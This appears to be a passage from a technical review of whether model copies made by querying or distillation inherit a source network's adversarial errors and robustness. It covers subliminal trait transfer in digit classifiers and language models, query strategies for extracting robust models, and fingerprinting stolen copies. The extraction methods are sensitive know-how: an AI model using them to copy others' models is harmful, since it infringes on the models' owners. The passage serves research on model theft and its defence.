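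Even the first four rows differ in more than model size. All the models start from publicly available pretrained weights, so two BERT-base classifiers begin fine-tuning with identical weights in every layer except the new output layer, while BERT-base and BERT-large begin with different weights. RoBERTa-base has nearly the same architecture as BERT-base but was pretrained separately, and its transfer rate was 11 points lower than the matched BERT-base pair's. Shared weights could explain this gap, but so could a more robust source. Juuti and colleagues, who trained all their networks from scratch, contrast their setting with other attacks that benefit from correlations between pretrained models.

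### Two attacked networks that differ only in their seeds

Katzir and Elovici tested how much starting weights affect transfer by training 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. They attacked two of the networks and used the other 100 as receivers. From each of 100 test pictures, they made 100 adversarial examples on each attacked network. They paired each example from one network with an example made from the same picture on the other, using identical attack settings, and compared the results of each pair on the receivers.

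The two attacked networks gave the same result in 80% of cases when any wrong label counted as transfer, and in 82% when the receiver had to give the same wrong label. About a fifth of the outcomes therefore depended on which network the researchers attacked.

Agreement of this kind can be high by chance when most attacks fail. If two unrelated attacks each succeeded 15% of the time, they would agree 0.15² + 0.85², or about 75%, of the time. When Katzir and Elovici left out the examples that had fooled no receiver, the choice of attacked network changed 73% of outcomes if any wrong label counted as success, and 86% if only the same wrong label counted. These higher figures apply only to the remaining outcomes, roughly one-quarter of the total.

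Hwang and colleagues found that new starting weights hardly changed their similarity score. This is compatible with Katzir and Elovici's result, because networks with different seeds can fail on a similar share of each other's adversarial examples without failing on the same ones. The attacks also differed. Katzir and Elovici's examples stopped just past the first decision boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. An owner who wants to recognise a copy from a few secret examples therefore needs to test them on several copies and several independent models.

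Katzir and Elovici also tested their MNIST examples on 100 random forests. The examples fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with only 8% for other convolutional networks, even though forests are a different family of model. How easily a model is fooled can matter more than how similar its architecture is to the source network's.

### Learning from unrelated outputs

Starting weights can have a much stronger effect when the copy's training data seem to have nothing to do with the source's task. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the version with a digit classifier:

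1. A network has the usual ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs. Both sets read the same hidden layers.
2. The source learns to classify MNIST digits. Nobody trains its extra outputs, but they change because the hidden layers change.
3. The copy starts from the same weights as the source did. It receives pictures of random noise and learns to match only the source's extra outputs.
4. The researchers test the copy's ten ordinary outputs on real digits.

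*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a copy trained on three extra outputs classified more than 50% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The copy was never trained on digits, labels or the source's digit scores.

A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this is possible. Let L be the source's loss on labelled digits. One step from the shared starting weights changes the source's weights by d, which points in the direction that lowers L fastest. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in the extra outputs for a small change in each weight. The source's extra outputs now differ from the copy's by about Jd. When the copy takes a step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

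s = c JᵀJd,

where c is a positive step size. The overlap between the two steps is

s · d = c (Jd) · (Jd) = c‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The copy's step therefore never points away from the source's. For small steps it lowers L, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a network has two weights and one extra output, and let J = (1, 2), d = (0.1, 0.1) and c = 0.1. Then Jd = 0.3 and the copy's step is s = (0.03, 0.06), which has an overlap of 0.009 with d. Now suppose the copy's first weight starts 0.5 higher than the source's did, and J stays the same. The source's new weights differ from the copy's by (−0.4, 0.1), so the difference in the extra output is −0.2 and the copy's step is (−0.02, −0.04). The overlap with d is −0.006, so the step raises L.

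Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by following the digit scores instead of the weights, and report that transfer strictly required shared starting weights in their digit experiments. But the calculation covers only one step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, point out that the overlap need not stay positive over many steps. In their digit experiment, it stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to what the copy learned.

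The guarantee also applies only to L, the loss that the source reduced. The source's errors on adversarial examples depend on how its outputs change with the input, and a step that overlaps with d may not affect this the way d did. The calculation therefore makes inherited adversarial errors plausible in this setting but does not prove that they occur.

### Tests of the shared-weights condition in language models

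In the language-model version, a source with a preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a copy on them. The copy may then acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two networks must share the internal structures that link a preference to particular numbers. If training on similar data does not produce those structures in both networks, they must start with very similar weights.

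Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition with two groups of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in their initial random weights, in the order of their pretraining data (Pythia) or in the texts themselves (OLMo). They fine-tuned many copies with different settings and counted how many gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The controls had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

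The table shows the share of runs that passed this test and, among those runs only, the median rise in the animal's probability.

| Source and copy | Pythia: runs | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: runs | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same initial weights, different data or order | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different initial weights, same data or order | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
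| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Only about 2% to 6% of runs would be expected to pass by chance, so transfer required neither shared initial weights nor shared pretraining data. Some transfer even occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But transfer was much weaker without a shared pretrained model. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the data order in Pythia, but slightly less than sharing the texts in OLMo.

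Only the first row meets the one-step calculation's condition that source and copy begin fine-tuning from identical weights. In the second row, they began pretraining from the same random weights, but their weights diverged during pretraining. The weaker transfer in the other rows is consistent with the calculation, which shows that shared weights are sufficient for a helpful step but not that they are necessary. Pretraining on text may also give separate language models some common structures that two digit classifiers with different random weights would lack.

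Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the added change can be. In one test with a Qwen model, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but reached only 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, it was only 12.9% without the standard instructions that had preceded each question during fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

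Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights. The digit experiment also produces transfer without LoRA, so the use of LoRA can't explain every case, though it may explain much of the variation in larger language models.

### The evidence for adversarial errors

These experiments all measure digit recognition or preferences, and none seems to have tested whether a copy that learns subliminally also fails on the source's adversarial examples. The nearest evidence comes from Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier. Giving a copy only the source's starting weights did not raise its agreement with the source on pictures altered with FGSM, but also training it on images in the same order raised agreement by about six points. Those copies learned from the source's answers to real pictures of clothing, which may determine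 more of a copy's behavior than a few extra outputs on noise do, so that less depends on the starting weights.

Shared starting weights have the best-controlled evidence for the transfer of traits in general, but not for the transfer of adversarial errors. The strongest comparison for adversarial errors is Juuti and colleagues' grid of digit classifiers, which supports choosing a copy with the source's architecture. The grid does not separate the effect of architecture family from that of network size, or show that a copy with a matching architecture inherits more errors. Testing inheritance would require an independent model for every copy in the grid, with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on true labels for the same queries. If a matching architecture raised transfer from the independent models as much as from the copies, it would add to the errors that networks share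 anyway, not to those that a copy inherits.

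## How queries and answers affect what is inherited

Two copies with the same architecture and starting weights can inherit different errors if their makers sent different queries to the source or received different answers. Queries can differ in where they come from, how many are sent and how far they are from the decision boundary. Answers can be hard (only the predicted label) or soft (a probability for each class).

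Most experiments on these choices have no independent model for comparison, but using a source that resists attacks partly makes up for this. Adversarial training produces such a source by attacking the network throughout training and teaching it to label the altered pictures correctly. A network trained only on unaltered pictures and their true labels has almost no resistance, so if a copy trained on unaltered pictures resists attacks, its resistance probably came from the source's answers. The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters them using that model's own gradients.

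### Copies of robust sources

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers on unaltered pictures, using only the source's soft labels. They attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. MobileNetV2 is a small convolutional network with about a fifth of ResNet18's parameters and a twentieth of the WideResNet's. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for changing its output when a picture is altered.

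| Source | Copy | Source's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Source's robust accuracy | Copy's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 76.5% | 76.1% | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Robust ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 76.5% | 76.9% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| Robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 92.5% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Robust WideResNet (TRADES) | MobileNetV2 | 84.9% | 85.6% | 56.6% | 21.7% |

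Unlike the experiments on adversarial errors, the first and third rows include a control, a copy made in the same way from a different source. The two MobileNetV2s differed only in which source's answers they learned from, and their robust accuracy differed by 38 points. Distillation can hide a network's gradients from an attack without making the network robust, as an earlier defence called defensive distillation did. The ordinary source's copy showed no such false robustness, but the results for these copies come from a single attack.

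Answers to ordinary pictures do not fix the whole boundary, so a copy can be much less robust than its source. The ResNet18 copies kept 86% to 90% of their source's robust accuracy, but the copy of the first WideResNet kept only 12%. That copy was also eight points more accurate than its source, although it was trained without true labels. The WideResNet may have fitted its training pictures so closely that its answers to them were almost the same as the true labels. The copy would then have learned much the same things as an independent model and become similarly fragile.

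Adding true labels had a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave them 1% of the weight in the loss, the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 copied from the robust ResNet18 fell from 38.2% to 28.4%. It fell to 9.7% at 5% of the weight and to 2.7% at half. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 76.9% to about 92% over the same range. The account of Ilyas and colleagues would explain this trade-off, because training on true labels encourages the copy to use fragile features that the robust source had learned to ignore.

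On CIFAR-100, a copy of a robust WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 1.3%, compared with 28.4% for the source. But the copy also classified only 25.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the source classified 59.9% correctly. Because the copy had barely learned the task, this result is weak evidence about whether copies can inherit robustness from a source's answers on harder data.

### Where the queries come from

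An attacker who lacks the source's training data can send other photographs or generate artificial ones. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of doing this. Knockoff Nets (2019) uses photographs from elsewhere. DaST (2020) and DDG (2021) use no photographs and instead train a second network, a generator, to produce pictures that are useful for copying. The paper's own method also uses a generator, but keeps its output similar to a small set of real photographs and pushes it towards the decision boundary.

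The table shows how often adversarial examples made on each copy with untargeted PGD fooled the source, which was a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. The photographs were 4,000 pictures of places, which have almost no overlap with either dataset's classes.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
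| Photographs of places (Knockoff Nets) | 22.0% | 16.9% | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| Generated (DaST) | 32.5% | 19.3% | 26.2% | 17.3% |
| Generated (DDG) | 42.3% | 26.9% | 39.3% | 27.9% |
| Generated from photographs, near the boundary | 77.5% | 75.0% | 64.1% | 61.2% |

Generated queries gave better results than unrelated photographs, but this may be because there were more of them. A generator keeps producing new pictures during training, while Knockoff Nets had only 4,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pictures' origin from the effect of their number.

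The experiment also had no independent model for comparison, and an attacker might do as well without querying the source. When Sun and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attacks made with their best copy succeeded 41% of the time. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples, made on one ResNet-18, produced the attacker's chosen label on a separately trained one 52% of the time. The settings differ, but these results suggest that real task data can help an attacker as much as many answers from the source.

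A 2023 experiment allows a closer comparison of origins because it keeps the source, the attack and the way of making queries the same. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues copied a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. In their method, BEST, they altered each picture slightly to bring it near the copy's decision boundary, then queried the source for its top label. The copies were also ResNet-18s and started from weights trained on other photographs.

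In the table, fidelity is the share of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images on which a copy agrees with the source. The last column is robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, calculated from the published figures. It estimates the fraction of a copy's correct answers that stayed correct under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

| Pictures used to make queries | Fidelity | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survived |
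|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5,000) | 82.3% | 29.8% | 42% |
| STL10 (similar photographs) | 73.2% | 21.9% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 20.2% | 34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.8% | 15.0% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (5,000 each) | 85.6% | 32.3% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 and STL10 (5,000 each) | 86.7% | 33.4% | 45% |

For the source, the figure in the last column would be 62%. The copy learned much less about animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers than from pictures from the source's own task, but more than a third of its correct answers still withstood attack. The origin of the queries therefore affected the copy's accuracy more than the robustness of its correct answers.

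### How many queries

The last two rows also show that adding 5,000 photographs from another dataset raised fidelity by three to four points and robust accuracy by about the same amount. In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues added 1,000 pictures from the source's own training data to the original 5,000, which raised the copy's ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points and its robust accuracy by 1.9.

BEST makes a new query from each picture in every round of training, so 5,000 pictures and 200 rounds require a million queries. Most copies reached their highest robustness after about half that many queries. In a shorter run with 400,000 queries, the best copy had a fidelity of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 27.0%, compared with 82.1% and 29.9% for the best copy in the longer run.

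Varying the queries made from each picture also raised the copy's robust accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and cropped the pictures and added noise before bringing them near the boundary. Without these changes, the final copy's robust accuracy was 19.4% instead of 29.8%. Goldblum and colleagues found that removing flips and crops lowered a copy's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 32.1%. The altered versions show how the source's answer changes or stays the same around each picture, although they add no new animals or vehicles.

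By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that their method performed similarly with 1,000 or 5,000 photographs. The photographs only guided the generator, which could produce as many queries as the attacker wanted from either set.

None of these experiments shows how the number of queries changes the excess transfer of adversarial errors. Measuring that would require training an independent model on the same pictures for each query set size.

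### How near the queries lie to the boundary

BEST finds its queries in four steps:

1. Take a picture and add a little random noise.
2. Use ten steps of PGD on the copy to make its class probabilities as equal as possible. With ten classes, the aim is 10% for each. No pixel may change by more than 8/255.
3. Send the altered picture to the source and record its top label.
4. Train the copy on this picture and label, then repeat with new queries made from the updated copy.

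Li, Xu and colleagues call the altered pictures uncertain examples. The copy cannot classify them confidently, so the source's label determines which way the copy's boundary should move. A typical photograph lies far from the boundary. The copy often gives it the same label as the source already, and so learns little from the source's answer.

The table compares this method with three others that used the same source and the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The second row shows the procedure Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, which takes gradient steps on the copy. The third row is for a method that makes adversarial examples on the copy but labels each with the source's answer to the original picture.

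| Training pictures | Fidelity, hard labels | Robust accuracy, hard labels | Fidelity, soft labels | Robust accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved towards the boundary | 81.6% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 1.8% |
| Gradient steps on the copy | 71.4% | 13.2% | 74.2% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 58.2% | 19.4% | 73.1% | 26.4% |
| Uncertain examples (BEST) | 82.3% | 29.8% | not needed | not needed |

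The copies in the first and last rows have nearly the same fidelity, but their robust accuracy differs by more than 26 points. An owner or attacker who measured only agreement on test pictures would miss this difference.

The copy's robustness in the main experiment depended on the robust source's answers. Li, Xu and colleagues tested whether the uncertain examples alone could have made the copy robust, since adversarial training also uses altered pictures. When they used the same method on a source without adversarial training, the copy was not robust.

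An attacker can also give a copy similar robust accuracy by training it adversarially. Li, Xu and colleagues did this with a copy made from ordinary queries. Its robust accuracy peaked at 30.4%, slightly above BEST's 29.9%, but later fell to 23.4%, and the copy was less accurate on unaltered pictures. A copy's robust accuracy is therefore evidence of inheritance only if nobody trained the copy itself adversarially.

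Sun and colleagues found that distance from the boundary also matters for attacks on an ordinary source. They penalised their generator when the copy's top class had a large lead over the next class, which pushed the pictures towards the boundary. They also rewarded variety within each class. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 with soft labels, a generator guided only by photographs produced a copy whose adversarial examples fooled the source 28.6% of the time. Adding either the penalty or the reward raised this to about 50%, and adding both raised it to 77.5%. Queries near the boundary therefore seem to work best when they are spread along it.

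### How much detail the answers give

An attacker can locate the original network's boundary between "cat" and "dog" by querying points on a straight line from a picture of a cat, at position 0, to a picture of a dog, at position 1. From hard labels for the two ends, the attacker knows only that the boundary lies somewhere between them. Each query at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it, so after ten queries the attacker knows the boundary's position to within 1/1,024 of the line's length.

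Soft labels can locate the boundary with fewer queries. Suppose the source assigns the first picture 95% "cat" and 5% "dog", and the second 27% "cat" and 73% "dog". The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is about 2.9 at the first picture and −1.0 at the second. If this logarithm changes at a constant rate between the pictures, it reaches zero about three-quarters of the way from the first to the second, so the two original answers are enough to locate the boundary.

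In a deep network the rate varies, so this is only an estimate. Still, the example suggests that hard labels should hinder an attacker most when the queries lie far from the boundary, because an attacker can locate the boundary accurately from a query very close to it, even with a hard label.

Sun and colleagues' results fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10, switching from soft to hard labels lowered the success rate by about a quarter for the photographs of places and by more than a third for DaST and DDG, but by only 3% for the queries near the boundary. The photographs are the cleanest test because they stayed fixed during training. The generators learn from the copy, so changing the answers also changes the queries.

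Soft labels made much less difference to copies of a robust source when the queries had not been moved towards the boundary. In the 2023 experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues, soft labels raised fidelity by 0.6 points and did not raise robust accuracy, which was under 4% with either type of label. The ResNet18 copies made by Goldblum and colleagues show that a robust model can be obtained from clean data alone, although Li, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that this is impossible. The ResNet18 copies learned from soft labels on the source's training set, which is ten times as large as the query set used by Li, Xu and colleagues. The copies in the 2023 experiment also started from weights trained without any defence against attacks, which may have given them fragile features.

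The small probabilities in a soft label carry some of the information. Developers often enlarge them by dividing the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities. For example, with T = 10, probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% become about 44%, 29% and 26%. Someone who receives exact probabilities can do this without the raw scores, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, a copy trained at T = 1 had a robust accuracy of 35.4%, and copies trained at T = 10 to 100 had 38.2% to 38.7%. Most of the useful information was therefore available without raising the temperature.

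Copies trained on soft labels also seem to inherit more of the source's ordinary mistakes, which would explain why Godinot and colleagues found them easier to recognise by those mistakes than copies trained on hard labels.

### Adding adversarial examples to distillation

Goldblum and colleagues also introduced adversarially robust distillation, or ARD, which makes an adversarial example on the copy at each step. The copy must then give the altered picture the same soft label that the source gave to the original:

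L(g) = average of KL(f(x), g(x + d)).

Here d is the change that the attack found, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the source's. The source never receives x + d, so ARD adds no information about the source's answers near x. It only requires the copy to give the same answer throughout that neighbourhood.

A MobileNetV2 trained by ARD with the robust ResNet18 as its source reached a robust accuracy of 50.2%, above the source's 44.5%. Some of that robustness can't have come from the source, because ARD still produced a MobileNetV2 with 44.6% robust accuracy when Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet18, whose own robust accuracy was 0%. Using the robust source therefore added less than 6 percentage points.

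When adversarial examples made on the source, with the source's answers to them, were added to ordinary distillation, the copy's robust accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Using the source's answers to x + d instead of its answers to x made ARD worse. These results don't contradict those for BEST, because BEST chooses queries where the copy is uncertain and therefore most likely to need correction.

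In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, labelling each with the average of the source's answers to the original and altered pictures. They also changed the attack that made the examples. The table compares their method with adversarial training and ARD on the same architecture. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is usually harder to withstand than PGD alone.

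| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.7% | 46.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| ARD | 50.7% | 45.8% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| DARD | 52.6% | 47.8% | 28.8% | 23.4% |

DARD outperformed adversarial training by 3 to 5 points under PGD and 1 to 3 under AutoAttack. This gain matters to someone who wants a small, robust network, but it does not measure how much the network inherited from its source. The network would have been fairly robust without a source. Zou and colleagues also do not report the source's own robust accuracy or test a copy distilled only on unaltered pictures.

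### Matching the source's gradients

For one CIFAR-10 picture, a soft label gives ten probabilities, nine of them independent, while the input gradient gives 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. The gradient also shows how the source would respond to changes that do not occur in the queries. In the linear classifier with black corner pixels, ordinary digits revealed nothing about the corner weights, but a single gradient would reveal all of them.

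*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) introduces KDIGA, a method that penalizes the distance between the two models' input gradients, much like the gradient matching that Jagielski and colleagues had tried. A thief who can only send queries can't use KDIGA directly.

They also derive a bound that shows what the gradients add. For any change d of length at most δ, the losses of the copy g and the source f satisfy

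|L_g(x + d) − L_f(x + d)| ≤ L_g(x) + L_f(x) + δ‖∇L_g(x) − ∇L_f(x)‖ + γ_g + γ_f.

The terms γ_g and γ_f measure how far each loss departs from a linear estimate within that distance. Training on answers to unaltered pictures directly affects only the copy's loss at x. Matching gradients also reduces the third term. Neither method directly limits the copy's curvature, γ_g, which tends to matter more as the change gets larger.

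Shao and colleagues tested the method on MobileNetV2 copies of a WideResNet trained with TRADES. In every row except the first and last, the loss weighted the true labels and the source's soft labels equally. The last column shows the average length of the difference between a model's input gradient and the source's.

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Gradient difference |
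|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 91.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.10 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.6% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 1.96 |
| Matched gradients | 93.0% | 44.5% | 17.8% | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.7% | 68.3% | 20.7% | 0.57 |
| ARD with gradients matched on altered pictures | 90.7% | 70.6% | 27.5% | 0.38 |
| Source, for comparison | 84.9% | 79.4% | 56.7% | – |

The first two rows compare an independent model with a copy. Training on the source's answers halved the gradient difference, even though the loss did not include gradients. This supports the idea that matching outputs also brings decision boundaries closer together. But the measure combines direction and size, and robust networks tend to have small gradients. The copy's gradients may therefore have become smaller without becoming closer in direction to the source's. The cosine between the gradients would separate the two effects.

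Matching gradients worked best against small changes, as the bound suggests. The copy kept 56% of the source's robust accuracy at 2/255 but only 31% at 8/255.

The difference was greater on ImageNet. With a per-pixel limit of 0.003, a robust ResNet50 had a robust accuracy of 59.4%. Robust accuracy was 2.0% for an ordinary ResNet18, 1.5% for a distilled one and 37.5% for one with matched gradients. However, matching gradients lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 54.2%.

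The penalty can also make a copy more robust than its source. A ResNet18 trained to match the gradients of an ordinary vision transformer had a robust accuracy of 25.0% under AutoAttack with the same limit, compared with 6.0% for the transformer. Comparing the copy with a model trained without a source, but with a penalty on the size of its own gradients, would show how much of the improvement comes from smoother outputs and how much from copying.

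### Whether vulnerability passes over more readily than robustness

Copies distilled from robust sources on unaltered pictures always lost some of the robustness, while an ordinary source and its copies all had a robust accuracy of 0%. This does not show that vulnerability is easier to inherit, because an independent model trained on unaltered pictures is also vulnerable. A copy could therefore have a robust accuracy of 0% without learning anything about its source's boundary. The difference between the copies of robust and ordinary sources is better evidence of inheritance. The robust ResNet18's MobileNetV2 copy had a robust accuracy 38 points higher than that of the ordinary source's copy.

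That figure can't be compared with the excess transfer of 7 to 17 points that Ojha and colleagues found in convolutional students trained to match probabilities. Robust accuracy is measured with a new attack on each model, whereas excess transfer is measured by testing the same altered pictures on every model. The sources, architectures and training losses also differed.

To compare how readily wrong answers and resistance to attack pass to a copy, an experimenter could make one set of altered pictures using an unrelated network, then use an independent model to select two groups from it. In the first group, the source is wrong and the independent model is right. In the second, the source is right and the independent model is wrong. The experimenter would then measure how much more often the copy gives the source's answer in each group than a second independent model does. The second model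 is necessary because the pictures were selected so that the first never gives the source's answer. If the copy's lead over the second model were larger in the first group, wrong answers would pass more readily than resistance to attack. None of these studies reports such a comparison, so the question remains open.

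## Errors shared by copies but not by independent models

An experimenter can test what a copy inherited by selecting altered pictures that fool the source but not independent models, then checking whether copies fail on them. Lukas and colleagues automated this selection by searching for conferrable examples, which get the same wrong label from the source and its copies but not from independent models. They wanted to recognise stolen models, but the search also tests inheritance because it compares copies and independent models on the same pictures.

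### A score for conferrable examples

For an altered picture x that the source gives the wrong label t, let C be the share of copies that also answer t, and I the share of independent models that do. The score is

score(x) = C × (1 − I).

The score is 1 if every copy gives the label t and no independent model does. It is 0 if no copy gives t, or if every independent model does. If nine of ten copies and two of ten independent models give t, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

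The excess in same-label transfer would be C − I, or 70 points in this example. The score and the excess can differ much more than they do here. If half the copies and half the independent models give the label, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the excess is zero. A score of 0.25 or less is therefore not evidence of inheritance unless the two rates are known.

### How the search works

The owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier first trains 18 copies on the source's labels and 18 independent models on true labels. In the main experiment, all 36 had the same architecture as the source, a small ResNet20. The search then has four steps:

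1. Run a picture through all 36 models. For each class k, average the copies' outputs to get cₖ and the independent models' outputs to get iₖ, randomly dropping 30% of the outputs each time.
2. Calculate cₖ(1 − iₖ) for each class and rescale the results to sum to 1. This combined output, m, is highest for a class that the copies favour and the independent models do not.
3. Adjust the picture to lower a loss with three terms, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.
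4. Record the wrong label that the source now gives. Keep the picture only if its score on the 36 models is at least 0.95.

With x as the original picture, x′ as the altered one and f as the source, the loss is

L = H(1, maxₖ mₖ(x′)) − H(f(x), f(x′)) + H(f(x′), c(x′)).

The first term falls as the combined output concentrates on one class. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the source's answer away from its answer to the original picture. The third keeps the copies' average answer close to the source's. All three terms had equal weight in the main experiments, but in a separate trial at ε = 0.025, cutting the weights of the last two to a tenth raised the average score on new models from 0.40 to 0.49.

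Only pictures that perfectly separate the copies from the independent models can pass the filter in the last step. If one of the 18 copies misses the label, or one of the 18 independent models gives it, the score drops to 17/18, or 0.944, which is too low to pass.

### Results on models outside the search

Lukas and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 test images, discarded those that did not fool the source model, and tried the rest on five new copies and five new independent models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates.

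| Largest change per pixel | Copies giving the source's wrong label | Independent models giving it | Excess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 43 points | 0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 23 points | 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

An excess of 43 points is strong evidence that the copies learned some of the source's adversarial errors from its answers. The independent models are a demanding control because they shared the source's architecture and training photographs. But the figure applies to pictures that the search chose for their selectivity, so it doesn't measure the share of all adversarial errors that a copy inherits. The experiment also had no copies of a second source for comparison.

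Larger changes transferred to more copies, but they were worse at distinguishing copies from independent models. This is because they also push inputs across the decision boundaries of most independent models, as long steps do with linear classifiers. Once 75% of independent models give the label, even a perfect copy can score no more than 0.25. Large changes are also easier for a thief to notice and block.

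### How far past the boundary an example should lie

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* expresses this trade-off as a formula. For a picture that all the models classify correctly, d is the length of the smallest change that brings it to the source's boundary. The owner extends this change to length τd, where τ is greater than 1.

At a distance of (τ − 1)d beyond the boundary, the source's score for the wrong class exceeds its score for the true class by about s(τ − 1)d, where s is the rate at which this gap grows with distance. Suppose each of a copy's class scores differs from the source's by at most e. The copy's gap is then at most 2e smaller than the source's, so the copy repeats the error if s(τ − 1)d is greater than 2e.

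An independent model starts with a lead of at least m for the true class, and its scores change by at most K per unit of distance. Its lead can shrink by at most 2Kτd, so it stays correct if this is less than m. Both conditions hold if

1 + 2e/(sd) < τ < m/(2Kd).

For example, let d = 0.5, s = 4, m = 6 and K = 3. The upper limit on τ is then 2. If the copies' scores are within 0.3 of the source's, the lower limit is 1.3, and any τ between 1.3 and 2 works. If the copies' scores can differ from the source's by up to 1.2, the lower limit rises to 2.2, and no extension of this change is guaranteed to fool every copy without fooling any independent model.

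The second case is more likely for a copy trained from scratch than for an edited version of the source's own file, because a new network's scores usually differ more. The owner has to estimate the limits from a finite set of models, and the method ignores the most extreme of these models because worst-case limits can leave no possible value for τ. An unfamiliar independent model can therefore still fail.

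*IrisFP* tries to reduce the trade-off by placing examples near where the boundaries between all the classes meet. If the source model gives one of ten classes 30% and the others about 7.8% each, the top class leads by 22 points, even though the image is close to every boundary. Near a single boundary, the model might instead give two classes 45% and 40%, a lead of 5 points. The method also builds several variants of each image, each with its own expected label, because an independent model is less likely to match the full set of labels than a single one.

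### Why independent models often give the same label

A rate of 42% among independent models is far from exclusive transfer. Random guessing would give the source's label about 10% of the time.

The search is part of the reason. The examples had nearly perfect scores on the 36 models used to make them but much lower scores on new models. If each independent model had a separate 42% chance of giving the label, only about one picture in 18,000 would get it from none of the 18. The search must have exploited peculiarities of those 18 models. Lukas and colleagues suggest that using a larger collection of models would help.

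Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar models when they made adversarial examples designed not to fool chosen networks. With full knowledge of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut the share of a ResNet50's adversarial examples that also fooled the VGG16 from 74.8% to 1.2%. The lowest share they reached was 5.3% when they knew only how the models had been trained and had to work with substitutes, and 12% when they could only query the models.

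Lukas and colleagues offer two explanations for the 42%. One is that some classes look alike. In their examples, the label often changed from cat to dog or from car to truck, and an independent model that misclassifies a cat will probably also call it a dog. This explains why the models chose the same wrong label better than it explains why they were wrong at all. Even if every mistaken independent model chose the source's label, these models would still have to be wrong on 42% of the pictures.

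Shared training data can also explain why models make the same errors. Independent models trained on CINIC, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10, gave the source model's wrong labels significantly less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. This fits the shared-features account of Ilyas and colleagues.

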